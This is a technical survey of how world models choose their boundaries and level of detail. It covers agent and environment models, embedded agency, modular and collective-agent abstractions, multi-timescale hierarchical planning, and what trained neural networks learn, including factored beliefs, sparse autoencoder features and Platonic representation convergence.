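Suppose the agent has just reset the bit and the reading is 1, so the bit is 1 with probability 0.9. Each hold provides another reading. By Bayes' rule, every 1 multiplies the odds that the bit is 1 by nine, and every 0 divides them by nine. Prediction therefore depends only on a tally, the number of 1s minus the number of 0s since the last reset. At a tally of 1, the chance that a hold will give another 1 is 0.82. At 2 it is 0.890, and at 3 it is 0.899. As the tally grows, the chance approaches 0.9 but never reaches it, so each tally gives a different prediction and needs its own state.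 Nothing limits how long an agent might hold, so the environment model has infinitely many states.

A simple controller connected to this environment resets the bit and then holds once. If the reading after that hold is 1, the controller holds once more before the next reset, and if the reading is 0, it resets straight away. The controller has three internal states: about to reset, about to hold for the first time, and about to hold for the second time. The smallest agent model has the same three states, because predicting the controller's actions from its readings requires only those three.

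The joint model has five.

| What the controller does next | Tally so far | Chance that the next reading is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | Any | 0.5 |
| First hold | 1 | 0.82 |
| First hold | −1 | 0.18 |
| Second hold | 2 | 0.89 |
| Second hold | 0 | 0.5 |

The tally doesn't matter in the first row because a reset makes the old bit irrelevant. The first and last rows have the same chance of a 1 but are separate states because the next action differs.

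The environment model records the tally but not the controller's plans, while the agent model does the opposite. If an environment state and an agent state together are enough to predict the joint stream, the joint model needs no more states than there are such pairs. Here the environment model has infinitely many states and the agent model has three, so the number of pairs is infinite and puts no useful limit on the joint model's size.

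### Actions that never occur

One can also build an environment model that covers only this controller's behaviour. This restricted model predicts the next observation as usual if the controller has some chance of taking the given action after the given history. After any other action, it returns a failure symbol from then on. In the example, it has six states, one for each joint state and one for failure. Baltieri and colleagues prove that merging states of the joint model always yields the restricted model's states, apart from the failure state. The restricted model therefore has at most one more state than the joint model, a limit that does not apply to the unrestricted environment model.

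So a compact model can predict an agent's experience perfectly and still contain nothing about what would happen if the agent acted otherwise. Given three holds in a row, the six-state model returns only the failure symbol. A neural network trained on the same data has no failure symbol, so it would return a number that its training had done nothing to make right. MuZero's models had a milder version of this problem with unfamiliar policies.

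Random exploration helps, but less than the definition suggests. If the controller reversed its choice one time in a hundred, every sequence of actions would have some chance of occurring. The restricted model would then make the same predictions as the unrestricted one, and the exact joint model would also need infinitely many states. But after two planned holds, a third would follow only one time in a hundred, so a learner would still see very few long runs. The definition only separates possible actions from impossible ones, so it doesn't account for how rare a possible action is in real data.

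Comparing five states with infinitely many also makes the larger model seem harder to use in practice than it is. Tallies above 3 give nearly identical predictions, so a model that stopped counting there would seldom be far wrong. It matters more that the two models can be used to answer different questions.

### Agents inside the world they model

A joint model treats the agent's own actions as something to predict. This is closer to the situation of a real agent, which is part of the world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difference with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he affects only through the controller and observes only through the screen. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed channels for input and output, is smaller than her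 world, can reason about and alter herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything else.

An environment model suits Alexei, whose actions come from outside the game. For Emmy, her next action is one more fact about the world, and predicting it too well causes trouble. She might compare actions by the probability of an outcome B given an action A:

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)}$$

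If she is certain that she won't take action A, this is 0/0. The failure symbol in the restricted model also marks an action with probability zero.

Demski and Garrabrant show that self-knowledge can also lead to a definite wrong answer. Imagine an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that the $5 pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". If P were provable, the agent would find the proof and take the $5. P would then be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can therefore prove that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, P is then provable, so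 given enough time the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Few real systems choose actions by searching for proofs, but an ordinary learner can get stuck in a similar way. If its model wrongly rates an action as bad, the agent avoids the action and never collects the data that would correct the mistake.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied joint prediction using AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. Like Alexei, AIXI models observations given actions. Wyeth and Hutter replaced this with a joint model of actions and observations. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the new version never properly learns a world in which each observation repeats the action. The probability it assigns to the whole sequence of correct observations shrinks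 to zero, while the probability standard AIXI assigns stays above a fixed positive level.

This is a worst case, since an adversary picks the actions and the agent's own policy might never produce them. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one also solves the problem for deterministic environments, though perhaps not for random ones. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) identifies a further difficulty. The joint agent's own behaviour is probably too hard to compute to be among the hypotheses it considers, so the agent may have no correct hypothesis about a stream that includes its own actions.

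Wyeth and Hutter prefer reflective AIXI, a version that uses a special oracle to put the agent and its possible environments at the same level of computability. This lets the agent consider worlds that contain agents like itself. But reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computation, and Emmy's problem is partly that her computation is limited.

### Splitting a model into modules

Boundaries can also divide the environment. In *From monoliths to modules*, Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025) work out when one large model can be split into smaller ones, each with its own inputs, outputs and memory.

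Their main example is a rover on Mars. Its camera images depend on its position, while its battery level and internal temperature depend on the weather and on how it uses its motors and heater. If a model distinguishes 100 positions, 10 kinds of weather, 20 battery levels and 20 temperatures, it has to track 400,000 combinations as a single block. Splitting it into modules for position, weather, and battery with temperature reduces this to 100, 10 and 400 states. Battery and temperature have to share a module because the battery's efficiency depends on temperature and the heater needs power from the battery.

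A split is exact if each module could run on its inputs and its own memory alone. When the memory states are known, the test is whether a module's present memory and future inputs make its past irrelevant to its future. Boyd and colleagues call the size of any failure Intransducibility. When only the inputs X and outputs Y are known, they use a quantity called Acausality:

$$AC[X \Rightarrow Y] = \sum_t I(\overleftarrow{Y}_t;\, \overrightarrow{X}_t \mid \overleftarrow{X}_t)$$

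This is zero if past outputs give no information about future inputs beyond what past inputs give. If it is positive, Y appears to anticipate X, which no module driven by X could do.

The procedure looks for the smallest group of variables that could be the output of a module driven by the rest, sets that group aside, and repeats. For the rover, it separates the camera and position first, then the battery and temperature, then the weather, leaving the motor and heater commands. An engineer can then drop the modules that a task doesn't need. A rover driving in full sunlight may need only the position module, while one parked overnight needs the others.

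There can be more than one exact split, as the greenhouse shows. The heater and worker descriptions are both closed, so Acausality is zero in both directions. In one split, the heater drives the worker, and an unwell worker recovers whenever the heater goes off. In the other, the worker drives the heater, which is always on when the worker is unwell and sometimes off when the worker is well. Both splits reproduce the records perfectly, but switching the heater off would cure the worker only if the first were right. Boyd and colleagues acknowledge that the result of their procedure can depend on how one breaks ties.

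They also acknowledge that the calculations need probabilities over long histories, and they have yet to test the method on trained models. A more basic restriction is that it doesn't allow feedback. Even the rover has feedback if its heater commands depend on the battery's voltage, and an agent and its environment always affect each other. Boyd and colleagues do show that the probability of any record of such a loop is the product of two factors:

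$$\Pr(a, o) = P_E(o \mid a)\; P_A(a \mid o)$$

The first factor describes the environment and the second describes the agent. But we can only write this factorization after deciding which variables are actions and which are observations.

### Treating several agents as one

Sometimes the useful boundary encloses more than one agent. People say that a company is pursuing a strategy, and AI safety researchers worry that several simple AI systems might together pursue a goal that none of them has. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a test for when a group can be treated as one agent. A simpler model with one agent in place of the group must be a valid causal abstraction of the detailed model, and that agent must respond rationally to some goal. The abstraction must hold under interventions that include changes to the rules of the situation,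 such as how often a given outcome brings a reward, so the simpler model must also predict how the group would adapt. Any behaviour is rational for an agent that is indifferent to everything, so a non-trivial agent must also change its behaviour in at least some circumstances.

Their example is the actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts the reward from each action, and its only goal is to predict accurately. The actor picks the action that the critic rates highest. Suppose a reward arrives with probability 0.9 in a good state and 0.2 in a bad one, and two actions lead to the good state with probabilities 0.3 and 0.6. An accurate critic predicts 0.41 and 0.62, so the actor picks the second action. If the two states swapped rewards, the predictions would be 0.69 and 0.48, and the actor would switch to the first. A single agent that wanted the reward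 itself would choose the same way in both cases, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds in general for their model.

This solves a puzzle about incentives. A standard test suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to influence the state of the world, yet the whole system seems to have one, and it does when treated as one agent. However, the proof assumes a perfect critic, and the one-agent model cannot represent tampering with the critic. An engineer still needs a model that separates the actor from the critic to work out what a faulty critic would do.

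A shared goal is not enough to make two agents act as one. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives a reward of 1 if both choose 0, a reward of 2 if both choose 1, and nothing otherwise. If each makes the best response to the other's current choice, they can both keep choosing 0, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent making both choices would always pick 1 for both. The pair does act as one agent if each chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a related case in which an agent has an exact copy and may control one robot or both, depending on where one draws the boundary around "yourself".

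Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much pollution to allow. They altered the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent. Compared with a forecast that ignored the alterations, this method reduced the error by 95.0 per cent under a voting system that maximizes citizens' total benefit, and by 88.6 per cent when each country adopted the median vote. It increased the error by 9.3 per cent when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country.

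The 95.0 per cent figure is the least informative, because the one-agent description is exactly right by construction under that voting system, and the remaining error comes from fitting the model. The median vote is a better test because the one-agent description was not guaranteed to be accurate there. Even so, the simulation made accuracy easier to achieve by giving every citizen preferences of the same mathematical form as those assumed for the countries.

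## One level of detail or many, in space and in time

If no single level of detail serves every purpose, it is normal for a system to need more than one model, as the actor-critic system needs one for its ordinary choices and another for its faults. Lange and Kording argue that no one model can capture all the cause-and-effect relations that matter to people, who choose a level that suits their goals and their limited memory. Their example is a bicycle, which people understand as a means of transport, as a mechanism of wheels and gears, and as something to keep balanced. Planning a journey, fixing a chain and riding require different parts of this knowledge.

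That observation is about people, but *AI in a vat* supports a version of it mathematically, for the case of an engineer who builds a simulated world to test an AI agent.

### Models that an agent cannot tell apart

Rosas and colleagues start from the interface between the agent and the simulated world, which they describe by the probability of each sequence of observations given each sequence of actions. Many different world models produce the same interface, and no agent could tell them apart from the inside, so the engineer is free to choose among them.

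In their example, a robot handles a deck of 13 cards. It can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and it sees only whether the top card is red or black. A model of the deck itself has 13! states, or about six billion. A model of what the robot can know needs only the colours seen since the last shuffle, which gives fewer than 17,000 possibilities. (Rosas and colleagues count roughly 13² by recording only how many cards of each colour have appeared. That is enough to predict the next card until the robot has gone through the whole deck, when the order begins to matter.)

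The best choice of detail depends on what the engineer wants. An engineer may want to use as little memory as possible so that tests take little compute. Seeing what the agent could have learned so far requires a model whose states are readable beliefs about the future. An investigator may instead want to trace a bad outcome back to its causes.

Saving memory usually begins with merging states that behave alike, but this can leave more states than a model needs. For example, an invented box stores two bits. A "load" button stores a random new pair and displays it. Two reading buttons display the left bit and the right bit respectively, and each then replaces the pair with a random one that stays hidden. An ordinary simulation needs four states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, because no two of them behave alike. But for either reading button, the chance of seeing a 1 from 11 equals the chance from 10,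 plus the chance from 01, minus the chance from 00. A model can therefore drop the state 11 and represent it as a combination of the other three, with weights of 1 for 10, 1 for 01 and −1 for 00.

These weights, called quasi-probabilities, add up to 1, as probabilities do, and give the right chance for every observation. But a weight of −1 cannot be a degree of belief, because nobody can be less than 0 per cent sure. A simulator can't pick a state with a chance of −1 either, so there is no sequence of world states for the engineer to watch. Rosas and colleagues show that models with quasi-probabilities can always shrink to the smallest possible number of states, and that practical methods exist for shrinking them. Some interfaces have no ordinary model that small, and even where one exists, Rosas and colleagues know of no general method for building it.

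If the model's beliefs need to be readable, the best choice is the epsilon-transducer, which they prove is the smallest model that an agent can keep up to date from its own actions and observations. It can be far larger than a simulation of the same world. For example, the environment with one hidden bit takes only two states to simulate, but its epsilon-transducer has infinitely many.

Running a model backwards also requires that, given a world state and the action that led to it, the agent's other actions add no information about the previous state. Shuffling breaks this condition in the model of what the robot knows, because each shuffle clears the record of colours. Working out what the record contained before a shuffle requires knowing how many cards the robot had moved since the previous shuffle. If the robot could only move cards from top to bottom or from bottom to top, a model of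 the deck could run backwards exactly, because every move could be undone.

All these models reproduce the interface perfectly, but they differ in size and readability. Even an engineer who has settled exactly what to predict may have to choose between the model that uses the least memory and a much larger one that people can read, though an engineer with a single aim might need only one model. Rosas and colleagues leave approximate models, the only practical kind for most real environments, to later work.

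### Fast parts and slow parts

A more common reason for keeping several levels is that some things change faster than others. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives the example of a building that loses no heat. Thick walls separate its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles, which all start at different temperatures. Suppose that temperature differences within a room halve every hour, while differences between rooms shrink by 1 per cent an hour. After seven hours, the differences within rooms are below 1 per cent of their original size, but those between rooms are still at 93 per cent, so one thermometer per room is enough. After about 19 days, the differences between rooms have also fallen to about 1 per cent, and one thermometer is enough for the whole building.

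Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable, because the interactions between its parts are weak compared with those inside them. In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Ando and Simon (1961) showed that the parts change almost independently in the short run, and in the long run affect one another only through one aggregate variable per part, such as a room's average temperature. These coarse variables are therefore slow variables. *A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems* (2015) extends the analysis to nonlinear systems and gives explicit limits on the error.

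*Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes* notes that the coarse description is accurate only over durations that depend on the system's dynamics. For example, one thermometer per room would be misleading in the first hour and more than is needed after a month.

In the greenhouse, the time step affects the choice of variables. Knowing whether the heater is on now changes the chance that it will be on in an hour by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Each further hour multiplies this effect by 0.2. For the worker's health, the multiplier is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

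| Hours ahead | Effect of knowing the heater's present state on its forecast | Effect of knowing the worker's present health on its forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.064 |

Suppose a modeller keeps a variable only if it changes its own forecast by at least 0.1. With a one-hour time step, the modeller keeps both variables. With a two-hour step, the modeller keeps only health, and with a three-hour step, neither.

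The greenhouse is not nearly decomposable, since one variable's memory fades only about twice as fast as the other's. Simon accepts that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny share of all conceivable ones, but thinks they are common in nature because complex things form more easily from stable parts. He compares two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 pieces. One builds stable units of ten pieces, then combines them ten at a time into larger units until the watch is complete. The other's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. If there is a 1 per cent risk of interruption with each piece, Simon estimates that the second man needs about 4,000 times as long. An exact calculation of the expected times gives about 2,000, which still supports his point.

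He was less sure that this explains everything. Systems without such a structure may exist and escape our notice, because following them would take more memory and computation than people have. If so, the levels people find in the world partly reflect which systems people can understand.

### Actions that last

An agent that plans over long periods needs long steps as well as short ones. In reinforcement learning, the standard tool is the option, an action that can last for many time steps. *Select before Act* (2025) defines an option by the states in which it may start, the policy it follows and a rule for when it ends. For example, the option "go to the canteen" can start anywhere in a building, follows a route and ends at the canteen door.

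Even in the greenhouse, where the only action is to wait, "wait until the worker is well" is an option that can start in state b. The worker recovers with probability 0.3 each hour, so the option lasts 3.3 hours on average, and it ends with the heater off two times in three. With this summary, a planner can skip the hours in between. If recovery earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is again 0.9, the option is worth

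$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 0.9^k \times 0.7^{k-1} \times 0.3 = \frac{0.27}{0.37} \approx 0.73$$

An agent that chooses only among options faces a semi-Markov decision process, in which steps can differ in length. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that options have their own dynamics and value functions, so an agent can plan with them much as it plans with single actions. Finding good options is harder, and according to *Select before Act* it still takes prior knowledge and manual tuning. *Multi-layer Abstraction for Nested Generation of Options (MANGO) in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to learn options, which it nests in layers. Each layer has its own abstract states, and an option changes the state in one layer.

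Newer world models learn long steps directly from recordings. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trains a fast model and a slow one that share an internal representation. Given an image of the goal, the planner uses the slow model to choose a few long steps. The state that the slow model predicts after the first long step becomes a subgoal, and the fast model finds the movements that reach it. A real robot arm using this method picked up and placed a cup in 70 per cent of trials and a box in 60 per cent. With the fast model alone, the arm never succeeded, because it has to move away from the goal before it can reach it, and a planner that looks only a short way ahead avoids such movements.

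Planning in long steps also leaves fewer plans to search. With four possible actions, there are about 10⁴⁵ plans of 75 steps. With five long steps and ten choices for each, there are 100,000. In Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, the second level raised the success rate from 17 to 61 per cent for goals 75 steps away. Larger single-level models did not reach that rate.

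Those two models differ in time step but represent the same details. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) gave each level its own representation and trained all the levels together. Each level's steps were twice as long as those of the level below, and each level learned to represent what it could predict over its own steps. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal 18 per cent of the time with one level and 73 per cent with three. The higher levels kept the robot's position but lost much of the detail of its leg movements, which repeat many times as it crosses the maze.

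Zhang and colleagues separated the effects of coarser detail and longer steps by planning with short steps only, but measuring the distance to the goal in a higher level's representation. The best success rate was 31 per cent. Dropping detail therefore helped by itself, but most of the improvement required planning at several levels.

The levels separated like this only when parts of the system changed at clearly different speeds. When the fastest part of the state varied less than twice as fast as the slowest, the second level dropped almost nothing. This fits Ando and Simon's theory, although the evidence is a correlation across a handful of environments.

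A slow variable can also be the wrong one to keep. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on videos of real robot arms, in which the room, lighting and objects changed between recordings but stayed much the same within each one. The room was the easiest thing to predict, so the model kept the room and lost the moving arm, and its plans were no better than leaving the arm still. The model recovered the arm only when it was also trained to infer which action had occurred between two successive states.

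### When another level makes things worse

In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added a slow level to an existing fast model without retraining the fast one. On Push-T with goals 50 steps away, the success rate fell from 52.7 to 38.7 per cent. When they replaced the slow level's subgoals with real intermediate states from recordings, it rose to 73.3 per cent. The fast level could follow good subgoals, so the main problem was the subgoals the slow level produced.

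The planner could try any long step that the slow model could represent, including steps unlike any in the training data. It found sequences that the slow model wrongly predicted would end almost exactly at the goal. The fast level had to reach the predicted halfway state, but the error in these predictions was about four times the model's error on real sequences of actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls a subgoal that cannot be carried out a "model-induced fiction".

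Caselli and colleagues then restricted the search to long steps similar to those in the training data. With a fixed series of subgoals, success rose to 64.0 per cent for goals 50 steps away. For goals 75 steps away, replanning worked better than fixing the series in advance, and succeeded 32.7 per cent of the time, compared with 18.0 for the fast model alone. The experiments show that adding a slow level can give worse results than using the fast level alone if the slow level sets subgoals that the fast level can't reach. They used a small model and mainly one task, so they don't show that extra levels generally do harm.

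Keeping both kinds of step in one model may reduce such mismatches. *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) uses a shared representation in which a longer-lasting step corresponds to a larger movement. The planner can predict the result of a subgoal in one calculation, without simulating each small step.

### Joining levels and checking that they agree

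Scientists often have detailed models of different parts of a system and want one coarse model of the whole. Ordinary causal abstraction relates one complete model to another. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) allows several detailed models to correspond to different parts of the same coarse one.

In their example, one model covers human hunting, deer, squirrels and berry bushes. Another covers wolves, eagles, red deer, fallow deer and squirrels. The coarse model's four variables are humans, predators, deer and squirrels. Connecting the second model to the coarse one means adding wolves to eagles to get predators, and red deer to fallow deer to get deer. The first model already counts all deer together, so its deer variable needs no change.

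Schooltink and Zennaro check each connection as one would check a causal abstraction, by comparing the result of simplifying before an intervention with the result of simplifying after it. The error is the largest disagreement between the two over all choices of causes and effects. Even this small example could fail the check if wolves hunt mostly deer and eagles mostly squirrels, because "ten predators" would then have no single effect on deer or squirrels, the same problem as with total cholesterol.

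Sound connections also let researchers combine data. Schooltink and Zennaro simulated 2,000 samples from one model and 4,000 from the other, and estimated how deer and squirrel numbers vary together. The estimation error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 0.34 and 0.77 for the separate data sets and 0.22 for the combined one.

More than one coarse model may pass this check for every detailed model. In the greenhouse, the heater model and the worker model are each exact, but neither describes how the heater and the worker are related. From state b, the heater has a 20 per cent chance of being off an hour later, and the worker has a 70 per cent chance of being unwell. Someone who treated these events as independent would predict a 14 per cent chance of both, but they never happen together. Schooltink and Zennaro conjecture that the coarse model would be unique if at least one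 detailed model covered every causal link and every hidden common cause.

Models with different time steps can contradict each other too. A simple check is to run the short-step model several times and compare the result with one long step. The worker description passes because it is closed. Two hourly steps give an unwell worker a 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 chance of being unwell two hours later, and a model fitted directly to two-hour gaps gives the same figure. The alarm description isn't closed. If the alarm is silent now, its hourly model gives a chance of silence two hours later of

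$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{6} \approx 0.333$$

while a model fitted to two-hour gaps gives the true figure, 0.34. The two-hour model is the one to trust for a two-hour forecast, but it has nothing to offer someone who wants to know about the next hour.

The planners described above make a narrower comparison. H-JEPA translates the lower level's predictions into the upper level's representation and searches for actions that bring those predictions close to the subgoal. A close match means the models predict that the plan will reach its subgoal, but the two levels' predictions may not match for other plans, and either level's predictions may be inaccurate.

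Extra levels also use more memory and reduce the amount of usable training data. The upper levels in H-JEPA learn from long clips, but many Push-T recordings are short, so a three-level model could use only 58 per cent of the data available to a single-level one, and a four-level model only 14 per cent. Zhang and colleagues think this loss of data is probably why performance on Push-T fell with three or more levels.

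A single, sufficiently detailed model can in principle answer every coarser question, but extracting the answer may require an impractical amount of simulation, with errors accumulating at each step. Keeping several levels avoids much of that work but requires a way to decide which level to consult. In H-JEPA, engineers fix the number of levels and the length of each step before training. In a greenhouse controller with an hourly model and a daily model, the worker's present health would be useful only in the hourly one, because after 24 hours it makes practically no difference to the forecast. A safety check that consulted only the daily model would give the same result whether the worker was well or ill.

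## What trained networks learn

Engineers choose a neural network's training data, architecture and task, but its variables usually emerge during training. Comparing trained networks can therefore help test the rival views. If a system's dynamics fix the level of detail, networks that predict the same system well should learn the same states, whereas if the task fixes it, changing the task should change the states they learn.

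### Separating a stream into parts

A transformer receives data as a series of tokens, symbols that stand for pieces of text or other data. At each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point. Shai, Marzen and colleagues reported in 2024 that when a transformer learns to predict the output of a simple process with a hidden state, these points form the same pattern as an ideal observer's beliefs about that state.

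In the greenhouse, someone who can observe only the alarm holds such beliefs and updates them each hour according to whether it sounds. Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about a, b or c. Two numbers locate the point because the three probabilities add up to 1. Histories that lead to the same belief belong to the same causal state. The 2024 result therefore favours the view that the dynamics determine the states, since training on prediction alone was enough to produce them.

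Beliefs about several things can be held jointly or separately. Someone watching two unrelated greenhouses, each with three possible states, could keep a probability for each of the nine combinations, which takes eight numbers, or keep separate beliefs about each greenhouse, which takes four. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which form a transformer learns. They ran five hidden processes side by side. At each step, three of the processes each produced one of three symbols, and the other two each produced one of four. Each of the 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations had its own token, and a start marker brought the total to 433. The transformer received only these tokens, with no sign that each combination token stood for five symbols.

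Beliefs about each process vary in two dimensions. A joint representation of all five processes needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while a factored one, with a separate set of dimensions for each process, needs 5 × 2 = 10. Activations would vary very little along many of the 242, so the researchers counted the dimensions that account for 95 per cent of the variation in the activations. By this measure, a joint representation would need 135 dimensions and a factored one 10. The network started at about 100 dimensions and settled at 11.

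The main network had four layers with 120 numbers each, too few for the full joint representation, but networks with 480 numbers per layer, which is more than enough, gave similar results. The researchers also varied one process at a time while holding the other four fixed. The numbers of dimensions that each process used added up to 14, and all five together used 12, so the processes shared few dimensions. The transformer still learned a factored representation when the processes formed a chain in which earlier ones influenced later ones, as long as the tokens accounted for all the links between them.

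Next they replaced some tokens with random ones, which made the processes impossible to separate exactly. Suppose each token reports two hidden fair bits, but half of all tokens are random. After a token that reports two 1s, each bit has a 75 per cent chance of being 1. A factored representation keeps a separate belief about each bit, so it loses the link between them and puts the chance that both are 1 at 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 per cent. The true chance is 62.5 per cent, because a genuine token is right about both bits at once.

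The transformer still learned separate beliefs about the parts. At every noise level, its representation moved to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With little noise it stayed close to ten, and with more it gradually added dimensions and predicted better. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are biased towards separating the world into parts, even at some cost in accuracy. Training may instead reach separate beliefs first because they provide most of the available improvement in prediction.

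All of this evidence comes from small networks trained on artificial data. The researchers knew the five processes in advance and used that knowledge to find them in the activations, which nobody can do for a model trained on ordinary text. In these processes, any information that helped to predict a later symbol also helped to predict the next one, so the experiment can't show whether a network would keep information that is useful only for later predictions. The results are also better evidence about boundaries than about level of detail. They support the hope that large models divide into modules of the kind Boyd and colleagues describe, but nothing in the task favored merging anything within a process.

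### Features that depend on the size of the tool

Nobody knows the hidden processes behind ordinary text, so researchers use tools such as sparse autoencoders to look for the parts of a language model. A feature in a small autoencoder often splits into several in a larger one, and Greenspan and colleagues treat this splitting as a possible sign of natural scales. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) examines whether any size of autoencoder gives a unique and complete set of features that cannot be divided further.

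One study compared eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 features, trained on the same layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one and measured how well the result reconstructed the network's activity. Some features improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller autoencoder had missed information. Others made it worse, because the smaller autoencoder already had the same information in another form.

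Larger autoencoders combine features as well as adding and splitting them, so their sizes can't be arranged as levels from coarse to fine. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can give each of the nine combinations its own feature, so that only one is active. Training penalizes active features, so it favours the nine combined features. When Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first, it broke a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They advise researchers to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task.

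This is evidence against a single natural level of detail, but it may reflect how autoencoders work rather than how networks represent things. A network could represent colour and shape separately, as Shai's transformer did with its five processes, and a large autoencoder might still assign a feature to each combination. Shai and colleagues note that beliefs use all of their dimensions nearly all the time. Autoencoders that look for usually inactive features are therefore poorly suited to finding them.

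### The underlying law or a shortcut

A different test is to teach a trained network something new and see what it generalizes from. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. The simulations followed Newton's laws, so a network that had learned Newton's variables should easily learn the force on each planet.

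Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on examples of gravitational force, then searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one formula, the force depended on a single mass, through the cosine of a cosine, and not on distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

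Researchers also tested networks trained on moves from the board game Othello. The networks' top predictions were legal at least about 90 per cent of the time. But when the researchers trained a network to output the whole board, it often gave a wrong board with the same legal moves as the right one. On new, randomly chosen tasks, five kinds of network all treated different boards as more alike if the boards allowed the same moves.

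This grouping resembles the greenhouse alarm, which merges two states that look the same now but have different futures. Two Othello boards with the same legal moves can allow different moves a few turns later, so the grouping isn't closed. According to Shalizi and Moore, a good predictor has to refine it. The networks may have done so, since other researchers had already read the board from the activations of such a network. But a network generalized from something closer to the coarser grouping that its training task had rewarded. The dynamics may determine which distinctions a good predictor has to contain, while the task influences which of them it uses to learn something new.

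A 2026 follow-up traces part of the failure on orbits to choices that the engineers made. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were as unrelated as distant ones, so the network had to learn which were close together. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that it had learned the rough order of the bins but not the fine detail, which one needs to calculate distances and therefore forces. In smaller experiments, the error in the learned map was roughly proportional to

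$$D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

for D training tokens and V bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Coarser bins gave a better map but less precise predictions.

Liu and colleagues then replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up. With a long record of past positions, the transformer fitted an ellipse and continued it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it learned to represent Newtonian forces instead.

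Closure favours neither of these models. For a planet orbiting a known sun, position and velocity determine the ellipse, and the ellipse together with the planet's place and direction on it determines the velocity, so the two models distinguish the same states. They differ if a passing object knocks the planet off course, because the old ellipse no longer describes its path but the force law still gives the new one. The causal view therefore explains why the Newtonian variables are better, but training on undisturbed orbits does not favour them. The network learned them only after people who already knew the answer limited its memory.

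### Do different networks agree?

In 2024 Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or something else. If true, this would support the view that good variables are those different minds would share. They tested the hypothesis on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they used a vision model to find the ten most similar images and a language model to find the ten captions most similar to the image's own. They then counted how many of those captions belonged to the ten similar images. More capable language models matched the vision models better.

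*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities among items and runs from 0 to 1. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that such scores can rise with network size even when the representations have nothing in common. For two unrelated sets of n random points in d dimensions, CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,000 points, that is 0.5 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.89 in 8,000.

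Deeper networks also have more chances to match by luck, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks require 144 comparisons, and two 40-layer networks require 1,600.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right images, and repeated the whole comparison many times. Let c be the score that shuffled data exceed only 5 per cent of the time. The corrected score for an observed score T is

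$$\max\left(\frac{T - c}{1 - c},\ 0\right)$$

An observed score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if c is 0.5. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for matching neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall layout or exact distances.

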